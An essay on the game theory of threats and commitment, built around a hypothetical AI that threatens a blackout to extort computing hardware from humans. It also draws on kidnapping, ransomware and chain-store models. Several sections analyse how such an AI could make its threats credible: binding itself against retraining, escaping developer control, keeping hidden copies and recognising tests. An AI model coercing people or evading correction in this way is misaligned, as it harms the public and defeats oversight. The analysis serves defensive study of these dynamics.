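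Readable programs can support threats as well as cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that always plays that player's equilibrium strategy. Both pure equilibria of the grid game are therefore program equilibria. In one, the AI's program cuts the power after any refusal and the humans' program concedes. In the other, the humans' program refuses no matter what and the AI's program backs down.

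The AI's threat in the first of these equilibria was incredible before, but it is now credible because the AI can't reconsider once its program is running. Since the programs can read each other's code, both sides' plans are credible, but this doesn't determine which side gets its way. A program that adapts to whatever it reads is at a disadvantage here, because if the humans submit a program that concedes whenever the AI's program would carry out its threat, the AI does best to submit a program that would carry it out.

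*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes a similar point in its survey of earlier work on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. It reports that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

Transparency can be partial. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a belief about the other program, as when an agent can question a model but cannot see its weights. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and simulated evolution also selected more of it. With no transparency, the players face the original game. Duclaux and colleagues warn that this cooperation may be unwelcome, for instance if one AI is supposed to report another's misbehaviour.

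### Whether a neural network can commit itself

Program equilibrium assumes that a reader can work out from the code what a program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 short strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments and strategy names removed, and 84% with every identifier replaced by meaningless text. Programs that involved chance were harder to predict. Newer models would presumably do better on such short programs.

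Neural networks are a much harder case. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast readable code with "opaque neural weights", and *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a system for recording what AI agents do, assumes that agents driven by language models are not formally verifiable. Humans with a copy of the grid AI's weights could run it through simulated refusals and see how often it cut the power, which would help them estimate p, the probability of a blackout after a refusal. But they couldn't be sure that the AI would behave the same way in a real crisis, especially if it could recognise the tests.

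Cryptographers can prove that a given network produced a given output. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that existing systems need 100 to 200 times as much work for some of the network's operations as for simpler ones. Such a proof would help the humans check that they had tested the same network that controls the grid, but it would not establish what that network will do after a refusal it has not yet encountered.

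A commitment may be easier to verify if it sits outside the network. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that runs an agent's requested operation only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the operation respects agreed constraints. Other parties can then rely on the agreement without inspecting or trusting the agent. The system seems better suited to promises than to threats. A check that blocks forbidden operations could stop an AI from cutting the power after a concession, but could not by itself force the AI to cut the power after a refusal.

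A commitment must also be hard to reverse. Humans who can edit the AI's weights can retrain it to back down, and the same access that lets them verify a commitment may let them remove it. If the AI could make itself unable to back down by changing its own code, the humans would have to ask why it couldn't change the code again after they refused. A commitment in the weights is convincing only if the humans can read the weights and neither side can rewrite them in time, and it is hard to meet both conditions at once. Today's developers can normally retrain their models, so an AI still under their control would find it hard to bind itself this way. It would be easier for an AI that had escaped that control or had delegated the threat to a system beyond anyone's reach.

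### Committing first to refuse

The humans can also commit. If they bind themselves to refuse, and the AI sees this before deciding whether to install the lock, it can expect −5 with the lock and 0 without it. It therefore doesn't install the lock, so the humans get 0 instead of −2.

Announcing that they never give in to threats would not be enough. Once the lock is in place, refusing gives them −10 and conceding gives them −2, so their policy would itself be incredible. They need something like the legal limits that Schelling describes in trade negotiations, where a government can hold its position because only the legislature can change the law, and the legislature will not meet in time. A law against giving computing hardware to an AI that makes threats might work if nobody could suspend it during a crisis.

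However, such a policy deters only an AI that would need a lock, not one that would gain from a blackout and is only giving a warning. Suppose the humans can't tell which kind they face, and an AI that needs a lock would install one if they had no policy. Without the policy, they concede and get −2. With it, they get −10 if the AI wants the blackout and 0 otherwise. The policy is worthwhile if the probability that the AI wants the blackout is less than one in five.

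When both sides can bind themselves, the first to do so has the advantage. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever first makes an offer with those words wins. He then supposes that the bargainers communicate by letter, so each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no deal.

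Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems might face this danger. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it worries about its reputation. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, even though all of them would benefit from learning and thinking more first. An agent that predicts another's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if it acted earlier.

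The table below shows the race in the grid game when neither side can see whether the other has bound itself. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans keep the option to concede | Humans bind themselves to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **AI installs no lock** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **AI installs the lock** | 3, −2 | −5, −10 |

The AI does better to install the lock if it thinks the probability that the humans have bound themselves is below 37.5%. If it puts that probability at 20%, its expected gain is 1.4, but it accepts a 20% chance of a blackout that neither side wants.

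The humans gain nothing by binding themselves in secret. If there is no lock, they get 0 anyway, and if there is one, they get −10 instead of −2. Binding themselves helps only if it affects the AI's decision, so they should adopt a refusal policy early and publicly.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as an attack. One objection is that such intelligent agents would foresee this outcome and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early would make them do so before they had thought it through. Another objection is that damaging fights are rare among people today. One of his replies is that an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, though this is less convincing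 if the AI could alter the code back just as easily. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Both may prefer to commit unconditionally rather than promise to withdraw if the demands turn out to be incompatible, because an AI that is known to withdraw invites the other to demand more.

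*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, takes the opposite view. It proposes, in part, that an AI could avoid the other side's influence by committing before simulating the other side. Within days the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The author still thought the proposal might prevent a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster, a useful but much more modest result.

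### Surrogate goals

A refusal policy is meant to prevent threats from succeeding, while a surrogate goal is meant to make failed threats harmless. Suppose an AI agent makes decisions for a business owner, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business. The owner could give the agent an additional goal of preventing the rival from burning $100, and make it care about this as much as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the owner loses nothing.

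Suppose the humans in the grid example leave their decision to a negotiating agent, and the AI has bound itself to carry out its threat. If the agent mistakenly refuses 10% of the time, the humans lose 10 when it refuses and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.8. With a surrogate goal, the agent would treat the destruction of some of the AI's own equipment, worth 5 to the AI, as if it were a blackout. If the AI then binds itself to destroy the equipment instead, the humans lose only 1.8 on average. The AI gets 2.2 in both cases, so it has no reason to object.

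Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal need not make the threatener worse off. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) consider this an advantage in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The agent's owner also doesn't need to work out in advance whether a threat is likely or how much to offer the threatener. But the threatener must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. The threatener may also be indifferent between threatening the surrogate and making the original, harmful threat, and so make the harmful one anyway. They suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, although this could backfire if the threatener doesn't understand the arrangement.

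The researchers tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered and corrected. Each scenario contained an ordinary threat, a threat to burn an equal amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A successful model would respond to the threat to burn money as it had originally responded to the ordinary threat, and would still ignore the pointless one. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared.

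The researchers compared four methods:

- They explained the surrogate goal in a prompt and asked the model to adopt it.
- They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired responses.
- They divided the task into three separate prompts. The model first detected a surrogate threat, then translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original.
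- They used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

They sampled each response 20 times and compared the probabilities of giving in. Fine-tuning matched the desired responses best, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. An advantage of the three-step method is that the model never sees the surrogate threat, so it cannot reason that the threat is harmless and ignore it. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, and produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

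A surrogate goal should affect only responses to threats, so that the agent doesn't spend its owner's resources on preventing strangers from burning banknotes. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could prevent money from burning although nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by roughly 1% to 5%, a simple prompt that let the model reason first by a little over 5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, while the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse, mostly because it refused more questions. The researchers favour the three-step method overall.

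The experiments show that one can edit a model's responses to threats quite precisely, even with models of that generation. They did not test the threatener's side, because the scenarios specified the threats in advance. A real threatener would have to notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and choose to threaten it. The responses were also limited to giving in or not, whereas a real victim might call the police or repair the damage. It isn't always clear what the corresponding response to a surrogate threat would be.

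Surrogate goals may also change what people demand. If a failed negotiation becomes harmless to one side, that side may bargain harder, which may lead the other to refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals may therefore work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the surrogate when it sets its demands has something to lose. In the grid example, the humans would have to give their negotiator its surrogate goal before deciding how firmly it should refuse, and before the AI bound itself to cut the power.

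## Uncertainty about what kind of threatener one faces

The AI needed a lock because the humans knew that it would rather back down than cause a blackout. If they were unsure of this, it might get its concession without binding itself. This would be a game of incomplete information, in which at least one player lacks information about the game, such as another player's payoffs.

Games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs were hard to analyse because the reasoning seemed endless. The humans' best choice depends on what they believe about the AI's payoffs, the AI's best choice depends on what it thinks they believe, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by treating the players' types as the result of a lottery at the start of the game. Everyone knows the odds, so the humans are unsure only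 about the result of a move they did not see. We can solve the new game like any other with hidden moves, for instance by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Types can represent several kinds of ignorance. The humans may not know what a blackout would do to the AI, how much the AI would mind, or whether the AI can cause one. Harsanyi showed that all of these reduce to ignorance about payoffs. For example, an AI that cannot reach the switch behaves the same as one that can reach it but would get so low a payoff from using it that it never would.

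### How much doubt is enough

Suppose the humans will supervise the AI more closely if it makes a threat and then backs down. An unresolved AI doesn't mind this and has the payoffs we have used so far. A resolved AI dislikes the extra supervision enough to value backing down at −8, so after a refusal it prefers the blackout, which it values at −5. The AI knows which type it is, but the humans know only that it is resolved with probability p.

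As before, they concede if 10p is greater than 2, so p has to be above 0.2. They may therefore give in to an AI that is probably bluffing. In general, if conceding lowers the victim's payoff by c and the harm would lower it by H, the victim concedes when

p > c/H.

A threatener that can choose its demand should ask for slightly less than pH.

| Probability that the AI is resolved | Largest concession if the harm is 10 | Largest concession if the harm is 1,000 |
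|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 |
| 20% | 2 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 |

A threatener that hardly anyone takes seriously can still get something if it threatens a great harm and asks for little. The humans' best protection may be to reduce the harm. If they already had a backup supply that cut their loss in a blackout from 10 to 3, they would concede only if p were above two-thirds.

Only an AI that would hold back after a concession counts towards p, since giving hardware to any other doesn't keep the lights on.

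In *Military Threats*, Slantchev separates the question of whether a threatener would carry out its threat from the question of whether its opponent believes it would, which writers on deterrence often merge. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, he would not have fought if the French had resisted, but they didn't know this and let him take the territory. In 1939 Britain and France were prepared to fight, but this didn't prevent war. An incredible threat can thus succeed and a credible one can fail, because the opponent has to act on a belief about the threatener's payoffs.

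### Selten's kidnapper

In a 1976 model of kidnapping, Selten studied a threat that works because its target is unsure whether it will be carried out. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes and extends his model. A kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom D. The family offers an amount C, from zero to D. The kidnapper then either releases the hostage for C or kills the hostage and gets nothing. The police catch him with probability q whatever he does, and if they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back.

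Killing the hostage never helps the kidnapper. It brings in no money, he dislikes it even if he escapes, and his punishment if caught is at least as severe as if he had released the hostage. He would therefore release the hostage for any offer, including zero. By backward induction, the family offers nothing and the kidnapping isn't worth the risk.

Since families do pay ransoms, Selten added a probability that the kidnapper kills the hostage irrationally, in anger at a low offer. This probability is

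a(1 − C/D),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. It is zero if the family offers the full demand, a if it offers nothing, and half of a if it offers half.

Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies. Raising the offer by one unit reduces the expected loss from a killing by aW/D. It also raises the expected payment by

(1 − q)(1 − a + 2aC/D),

partly because the ransom is higher and partly because the family is more likely to end up paying it. The family should keep raising its offer as long as the reduction in expected loss is larger than the increase in expected payment. The increase is greatest when C equals D, where it is (1 − q)(1 + a). So the family pays in full if aW/D is at least that large, which means that

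D ≤ aW/((1 + a)(1 − q)).

If the demand is higher than this, the family offers less than the full amount, and if the demand is above aW/((1 − a)(1 − q)), the family offers nothing. With a = 0.2, W = 100 and q = 0.25, these limits are about 22 and 33.

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 6.7% |
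| 30 | 6.7 | 15.6% |
| 40 | 0 | 20% |

A kidnapper who demands more than 22.2 gets a lower offer and is more likely to kill the hostage, which he doesn't want to do either. His best demand is therefore the highest one that the family will pay in full,

D = aW/((1 + a)(1 − q)).

This is close to what the rule for concessions would give. If the family could only pay in full or refuse, and a refusal meant a 20% chance of losing 100, it would pay up to 26.7, since it expects to recover a quarter of any ransom. The kidnapper gets less than that because the family can also make a partial offer, which partly reduces the risk.

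In this model, the family pays a ransom only because the kidnapper might kill the hostage irrationally. If a is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the ransom falls to about 12. If a is 0.01, the ransom is 1.3, and it approaches zero as a does. A family certain that the kidnapper was rational would pay nothing, however much it loved the hostage.

Better policing leads to fewer kidnappings but higher ransom demands in those that still happen. If the chance of capture rises from 25% to 50%, the kidnapper's best demand rises from 22 to 33, because the family is more likely to get its money back. But he is also more likely to lose the ransom, so on average he keeps 16.7 in both cases, while his expected punishment doubles.

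Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture be q₀ if the kidnapper releases the hostage and q₁ if he kills the hostage. If q₁ is higher because the police search harder for killers, releasing the hostage remains the better choice. If q₀ is higher, perhaps because a released hostage can identify the kidnapper, killing may become rational. Suppose capture lowers his payoff by 100 in either case, killing without capture lowers it by 10, and the chance of capture is 60% after a release and 20% after a killing. Killing then gives him an expected payoff of −28, and releasing the hostage for a ransom of C gives him 0.4C − 60. He would kill the hostage if offered less than 80, so his threat is credible even though he is rational.

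The extension also allows the family to suffer more if the killer remains free. Under Iqbal and colleagues' formula, raising q₁ then lowers the best demand, although they write that it raises it. If the family's loss is 100 when the killer escapes and 80 when the police catch him, raising q₁ from 25% to 75% lowers the demand from 21.1 to 18.9, with a and q₀ as before. The family's expected loss from a killing is slightly smaller when the killer is more likely to be caught, so the family will pay slightly less to prevent it.

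### Ransomware

*To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies Selten's model to ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. The criminal gains nothing by leaving the files locked, so a rational one would accept any offer worth the effort of decrypting them. If a is zero, the ransom is zero and the attack isn't worth making.

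They point out that only the victim's perception of a matters. This makes the model easier to accept, since the criminal can be rational as long as the victim isn't sure of it. They also suggest that a criminal who refuses all counter-offers effectively has a high a and can demand nearly everything the files are worth to the victim, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Even if a is close to 1 and there is no chance of capture, the best demand is only half the value of the files, because a victim who makes a partial offer still has a fair chance of recovering them. A criminal could get nearly the full value by ruling out partial offers, but only if the victim believed he would turn one down.

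The victim must also believe that paying will get the files back. If the files are lost with probability b even after payment, the criminal's best demand falls by that proportion, so a b of 25% lowers a demand of 22.2 to 16.7. The criminal therefore wants victims to believe that he will destroy their files if they refuse and return them if they pay. Cartwright and colleagues observe that this reputation is hard to build, since a victim who posts online that the criminals destroyed her files may not explain how the bargaining went. If the criminal can keep the money without returning the files, and returning them takes even a little effort, a victim in a one-off encounter has no reason to pay.

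Some newer ransomware also steals data, which the criminals can sell. Carrying out the threat may then be profitable in itself, which would make the announcement a warning. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that the usual defences of keeping backups and never paying may fail to remove the incentive to attack. A backup reduces W to almost nothing when the threat is to destroy files, but it doesn't stop the criminals from selling a copy.

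### What the threat itself reveals

The relevant p is the humans' belief when they decide, after hearing the threat, because the threat may change that belief. In an example from Slantchev's book, a state values a disputed territory at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. It would fight only if it valued the territory at more than 3/4, and it threatens only if it values it at more than 1/2. Before any threat, the chance that it would fight is 25%. A threat rules out the lower half of the possible values, so by Bayes' rule the chance rises to 50%.

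The threat is informative here only because some states that would not fight also don't threaten. In the grid game, an unresolved AI has no reason not to threaten. If the humans concede, it gets 3, and if they refuse, it backs down and is no worse off than before. When both types threaten, which game theorists call pooling, the humans learn nothing from the threat and p doesn't change.

If p starts above 0.2, the humans concede to both types. If p is only 0.1, a threat that requires no sacrifice to make never works. If the humans conceded even occasionally, every unresolved AI would make the threat, so at most one threat in ten would come from a resolved AI, and the humans would do better to refuse them all. The resolved AI suffers most because, if refused, it would have to choose between a blackout and a retreat it dreads, so it does better to make no demand.

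An AI that is serious about its threat would like to tell the humans so, but an AI that is bluffing would use the same words. Slantchev makes this point about political leaders in a crisis. If a statement convinced the opponent, bluffers would start making it too, until it no longer convinced anybody.

A costly signal can solve this problem if a resolved AI will accept a larger loss to send it than an unresolved one will. Suppose the AI can destroy some of its own computers while the humans watch, before they decide, and that this loss is the same whatever happens next. If both types valued the concession at 3, the signal wouldn't help, because any loss that deterred the unresolved AI would also deter the resolved one. But an AI that would rather cause a blackout than retreat may also want the hardware more. Suppose the resolved AI values the concession at 6, and p is again 0.1.

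| AI's loss from the signal | Who sends it | Humans' belief that the sender is resolved | How often the humans concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every resolved AI and four in nine unresolved ones | 20% | Two times in three |
| 3.1 | Only resolved AIs | 100% | Always |

With a loss of 2, the unresolved AI is indifferent between bluffing and staying silent, since a two-thirds chance of 3 is worth 2. With a loss of 3.1, it would be worse off bluffing even if the bluff were certain to succeed. A resolved AI gets 2.9 with a loss of 3.1 and only about 0.3 with a loss of 2, so it has good reason to destroy more.

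In other equilibria, the humans ignore the signal and nobody sends it. With a loss of 3.1, these equilibria are hard to defend, because only a resolved AI could hope to gain by sending the signal, and the humans should be able to work this out. Slantchev uses the same argument to rule out most of the bluffing equilibria in a model of states that can burn money to show their resolve.

Fearon (1997) distinguished sunk costs like these from tying one's hands, which means creating a penalty for backing down. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A large enough penalty commits even an unresolved AI to its threat, so the humans no longer need to know its type. Burning resources doesn't change whether the AI prefers retreat or blackout, and only gives the humans information about that preference.

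Many real actions both sink costs and tie hands. An army that mobilises spends money it cannot recover, and it also improves its chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive than retreat. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) found that such signals make bluffing possible again. In experiments, Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* found that all four mechanisms made signals more credible when the costs were high: sunk costs, tied hands, instalment costs (which fall due later) and reducible costs (which the sender can partly recover). Reducible costs worked even when they were low.

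### Three doubts about an AI

When the threatener is an AI, p can reflect the humans' uncertainty about at least three questions, each of which calls for different evidence: whether the AI can cause a blackout, how much a blackout would hurt it, and how it would weigh that harm against retreat.

Capability is the easiest thing for the AI itself to prove. Suppose the humans think there is a 50% chance that it controls the grid, and a 30% chance that it would cause a blackout if it could. The chance of a blackout after a refusal is then 15%, so they refuse. If the AI switches off the lights for ten seconds, the chance rises to 30% and they should concede, although they have learnt nothing about whether it would carry out the threat. When the humans knew its payoffs, the same demonstration made no difference.

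The humans can look for their own evidence by inspecting the control system or having engineers try to break into it. Ordinary tests of AI ability are less useful. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a conflict. AI systems may also behave unexpectedly in conditions their developers did not test.

Whether the AI depends on the grid is partly an engineering question. The humans can find out where its computers are, which of them have generators and how long the fuel would last. They can also disconnect one site and see what stops working. They will find it harder to establish that the AI has no copies elsewhere. A hidden copy on another continent could make a blackout harmless to the AI, and a search that finds nothing proves little if the searchers don't know where to look.

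The AI's goals are the hardest to check. Its own statements are weak evidence, since an AI without resolve would also claim to have it. Its behaviour in simulated refusals is better evidence if it cannot tell the simulation from a real crisis. Researchers may also be able to examine its internal workings directly with interpretability tools, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists among the ways an AI might make its commitments verifiable.

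Such tools would help a resolved AI get its way and expose an unresolved one, so an AI that refuses inspection gives the humans some reason to think it is bluffing. The reason is weak, though, because a resolved AI might also refuse for fear that inspectors would use their access to retrain it.

The humans should treat the three answers as related. An AI with computers elsewhere is more likely to be able to survive a blackout and more likely to want one, so evidence that it has such computers should raise both estimates. Goldstein also expects many people to underestimate the danger because they doubt that an AI could ever be a real agent. In the grid game, such people would set p at zero and refuse every demand, even from a resolved AI.

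### When the AI is unsure about the humans

The humans can also be of different types. Suppose some expect one concession to lead to many more, and therefore value conceding at −12. These firm humans would refuse even if a blackout were certain, since a blackout would give them −10. The others value conceding at −2, as before. The AI cannot tell which type it faces, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the humans are firm.

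A resolved AI that values the concession at only 3 expects 3 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.6 from making the threat, so it goes ahead. It gets its hardware if the humans aren't firm, but if they are, they refuse and it causes the blackout, which leaves the AI with −5 and the humans with −10. The blackout happens only because the AI doesn't know whether the humans are firm. If it had known that they were, it would have made no demand, and both sides would have had 0. If half of all such AIs are resolved, 15% of these encounters end in a blackout.

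Slantchev finds the same pattern in a crisis between two states. They never go to war when each knows how much the other values the disputed good, but when neither knows, every threat carries some risk of war, even though both states would rather give up the good than fight for it.

Firm humans would gain by convincing the AI in advance that they never give in, but so would the others, so an announcement alone is not credible. Preparation can be more persuasive. Suppose all the humans build the backup supply before the AI makes its demand, which lowers their payoff by 1 and reduces the harm from a blackout to 3. Even those who were willing to concede before will now refuse if p is below two-thirds. An AI that sees the backup should expect a refusal, so a resolved one makes no threat. The humans lose 1, which is better than losing 2 by conceding.

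A threatener that is unsure how much its victim can lose may demand more than the victim will pay. In one version of the model by Cartwright and colleagues, the criminal cannot tell which victims value their files more. Suppose a is 0.2, there is no chance of capture, and the files are worth 200 to 60% of victims and 100 to the rest. Every victim would pay 16.7, but a demand of 33.3, which only the first group will pay, brings in an average of 20 per victim. The criminal therefore demands 33.3, and the other 40% offer nothing and lose their files.

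Two sides may also disagree about who would win a fight. If humans and AI in Goldstein's bargaining example each think they have a 70% chance of winning the four-fifths of the resources that survive a war, each expects fighting to yield 56% of the original resources, and no division can give both that much. He thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI, because they have never fought and may interpret the same evidence differently. It also weakens one of Harsanyi's main assumptions, that both sides know the odds of the lottery that determines their types. Harsanyi extended his theory to players who disagree about those odds, but much of its simplicity depends on their agreeing.

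Uncertainty about an opponent can cause a conflict even if it has disappeared by the time the conflict starts. In Slantchev's model of mobilisation, a defender builds up its forces without knowing how much its challenger values the disputed territory. The challenger sees this and may build up its own. Both armies may end up large enough that each side prefers fighting to retreating, but too small to make the other retreat, so they fight even though they now understand each other perfectly. Something similar could happen with the grid. While each side is unsure of the other, the AI might buy generators that fully protect it from a blackout, and the humans might build their backup. A resolved AI would then lose nothing more by causing a blackout, and the humans, with only 3 at stake, would have much less reason to prevent one by conceding.

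## Reputation when threats are repeated

In a single encounter, the humans concede only if they think the AI has at least a one-in-five chance of carrying out its threat. But an AI that expects to make many more demands has another reason to carry out a threat, because later victims may hear about it. In *The chain store paradox* (1974, published in a journal in 1978), Selten examined whether a threatener can build a reputation this way, and found that the standard theory rules it out even where it seems most natural.

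### The chain store game

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and everybody sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| What happens in a town | Competitor's payoff | Chain's payoff |
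|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

If there were only one town, the threat of a price war would be incredible, because the chain would get 0 by fighting and 2 by accommodating. With 20 towns, it seems the chain could fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

Backward induction, however, shows that the chain will never fight. In town 20 there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain accommodates regardless of what happened earlier, and competitor 20 enters. In town 19, fighting would reduce the chain's payoff by 2 and would not keep competitor 20 out, so the chain accommodates again, and competitor 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter, the chain accommodates each of them, and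 its total payoff is 40.

Even a long series of price wars wouldn't deter competitors. Trockel (1986) explains in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that the chain cannot convince them that it likes fighting, because they all know it doesn't. So a competitor who has watched 19 price wars still expects the chain to accommodate the next shop.

Suppose the chain plans to fight in the first 17 towns and accommodate in the last three. If this keeps the first 17 competitors out, the chain gets 91. Even if ten of them enter and the chain fights them all, it gets 41, still more than 40.

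Selten accepted that the induction was valid. But in a passage quoted in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023), he wrote that he would follow the deterrence plan if he had to play as the chain. In his experience, mathematically trained people also saw that the argument was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". The paradox is therefore a conflict between the theory and what sensible people would do, not a contradiction within the theory. He warned readers in the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* not to mistake the story for a model of a real situation.

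To explain the conflict, Selten suggested that people make decisions on three levels:

- On the level of routine, they rely on what happened in past situations that seem similar, though their criteria of similarity may be crude.
- On the level of imagination, they picture how events would probably unfold after each choice.
- On the level of reasoning, they analyse the situation deliberately, using explicit assumptions, as game theorists do.

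People decide by routine which levels to use and which answer to follow if the levels disagree, so reasoning does not make the final decision. The chain's manager may understand the induction perfectly and still act on a mental picture of competitors becoming too afraid to enter after two or three price wars. This account plausibly explains how someone can ignore an argument they accept, but it doesn't predict when they will, or whether the competitors would stay out.

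### A small doubt about the chain

Rosenthal blamed the paradox on the assumption of complete information. Two 1982 papers in the same journal issue, one by Kreps and Wilson and the other Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed how much changes without that assumption.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain has a small probability p of being a fighter, a type that gains from the price war itself. Otherwise it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs in the table. An ordinary chain cannot commit to fighting, but it can imitate a fighter.

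Competitor 20 knows that an ordinary chain would accommodate. Entering gives this competitor 2(1 − p) on average and staying out gives 1, so it stays out if p is above one half.

Suppose p is below one half when competitor 19 enters. An ordinary chain would lose 2 by fighting but gain 3 if the fight kept competitor 20 out. If ordinary chains always fought, competitor 20 would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If they never fought, a fight would prove that the chain was a fighter, so an ordinary chain would want to fight. In equilibrium, the ordinary chain therefore randomises, so that p rises to exactly one half after a fight.

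Let F be the probability of a fight, counting both types. By Bayes' rule, a fight changes p to p/F. Setting the new value equal to one half gives F = 2p. Competitor 19 stays out if F is above one half, so p must be above one quarter.

Each extra town halves the required doubt in the same way. With n competitors left, including the one now deciding, that competitor stays out if

p > (1/2)ⁿ.

At the start, n is 20, so a doubt of about one in a million is enough to deter the first competitor. It deters only the first, because deterring the second takes a doubt of about one in 500,000.

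| Initial chance that the chain is a fighter | Competitors certain to stay out | Ordinary chain's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 73 |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 91 |

With a doubt of one in ten, the ordinary chain expects the same 91 as under the deterrence plan. In a longer game, a much smaller doubt can deter most competitors. If there were 1,000 towns, a doubt of one in a million would keep out the first 981 competitors, because for a given doubt, deterrence depends only on the number of towns still to come.

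### How beliefs change

Suppose the chain initially has a 10% chance of being a fighter. The table shows what would happen after an entry in each town if the chain has never accommodated anyone. For towns 19 and 20, it shows what would happen if there was also a fight in the previous town.

| Town | What the competitor does | Chance of a fight after entry | Belief that the chain is a fighter after a fight |
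|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | Stays out | 100% | 10% |
| 17 | Stays out | 80% | 12.5% |
| 18 | Enters | 40% | 25% |
| 19 | Stays out two times in three | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | Stays out two times in three | 50% | 100% |

In the first 16 towns, both types would fight, so a fight would not change anyone's belief and would only preserve the chain's reputation. Fights become informative towards the end, when an ordinary chain is increasingly tempted to stop fighting.

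Accommodation has a much larger effect. Since a fighter never accommodates, a single accommodation reduces the belief that the chain is a fighter to zero, and all the remaining competitors enter. So an ordinary chain would fight in town 1. It would lose 2 by fighting, but by accommodating it would lose 3 in each of the next 16 towns.

Nobody learns anything when a competitor stays out, so if competitor 19 stays out, the belief remains at 25%, too low to deter competitor 20. Competitors 19 and 20 stay out two times in three because at that rate an ordinary chain that has just fought expects to gain 3 × 2/3 = 2, exactly what it lost by fighting.

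Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is easy to destroy in their model, and that this fragility makes it more valuable. If competitors could excuse an occasional accommodation as a mistake, the chain would have less reason to fight every time.

### How far the solution can be trusted

Kreps and Wilson's model has other sequential equilibria, some of them strange. Suppose there are two towns and a two-thirds chance that the chain is a fighter. In one equilibrium, the first competitor enters and both types of chain accommodate, because the second competitor would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. Kreps and Wilson rule this out by requiring that fighting never makes the chain seem less likely to be a fighter. With this mild requirement, the path of play is unique except in borderline cases.

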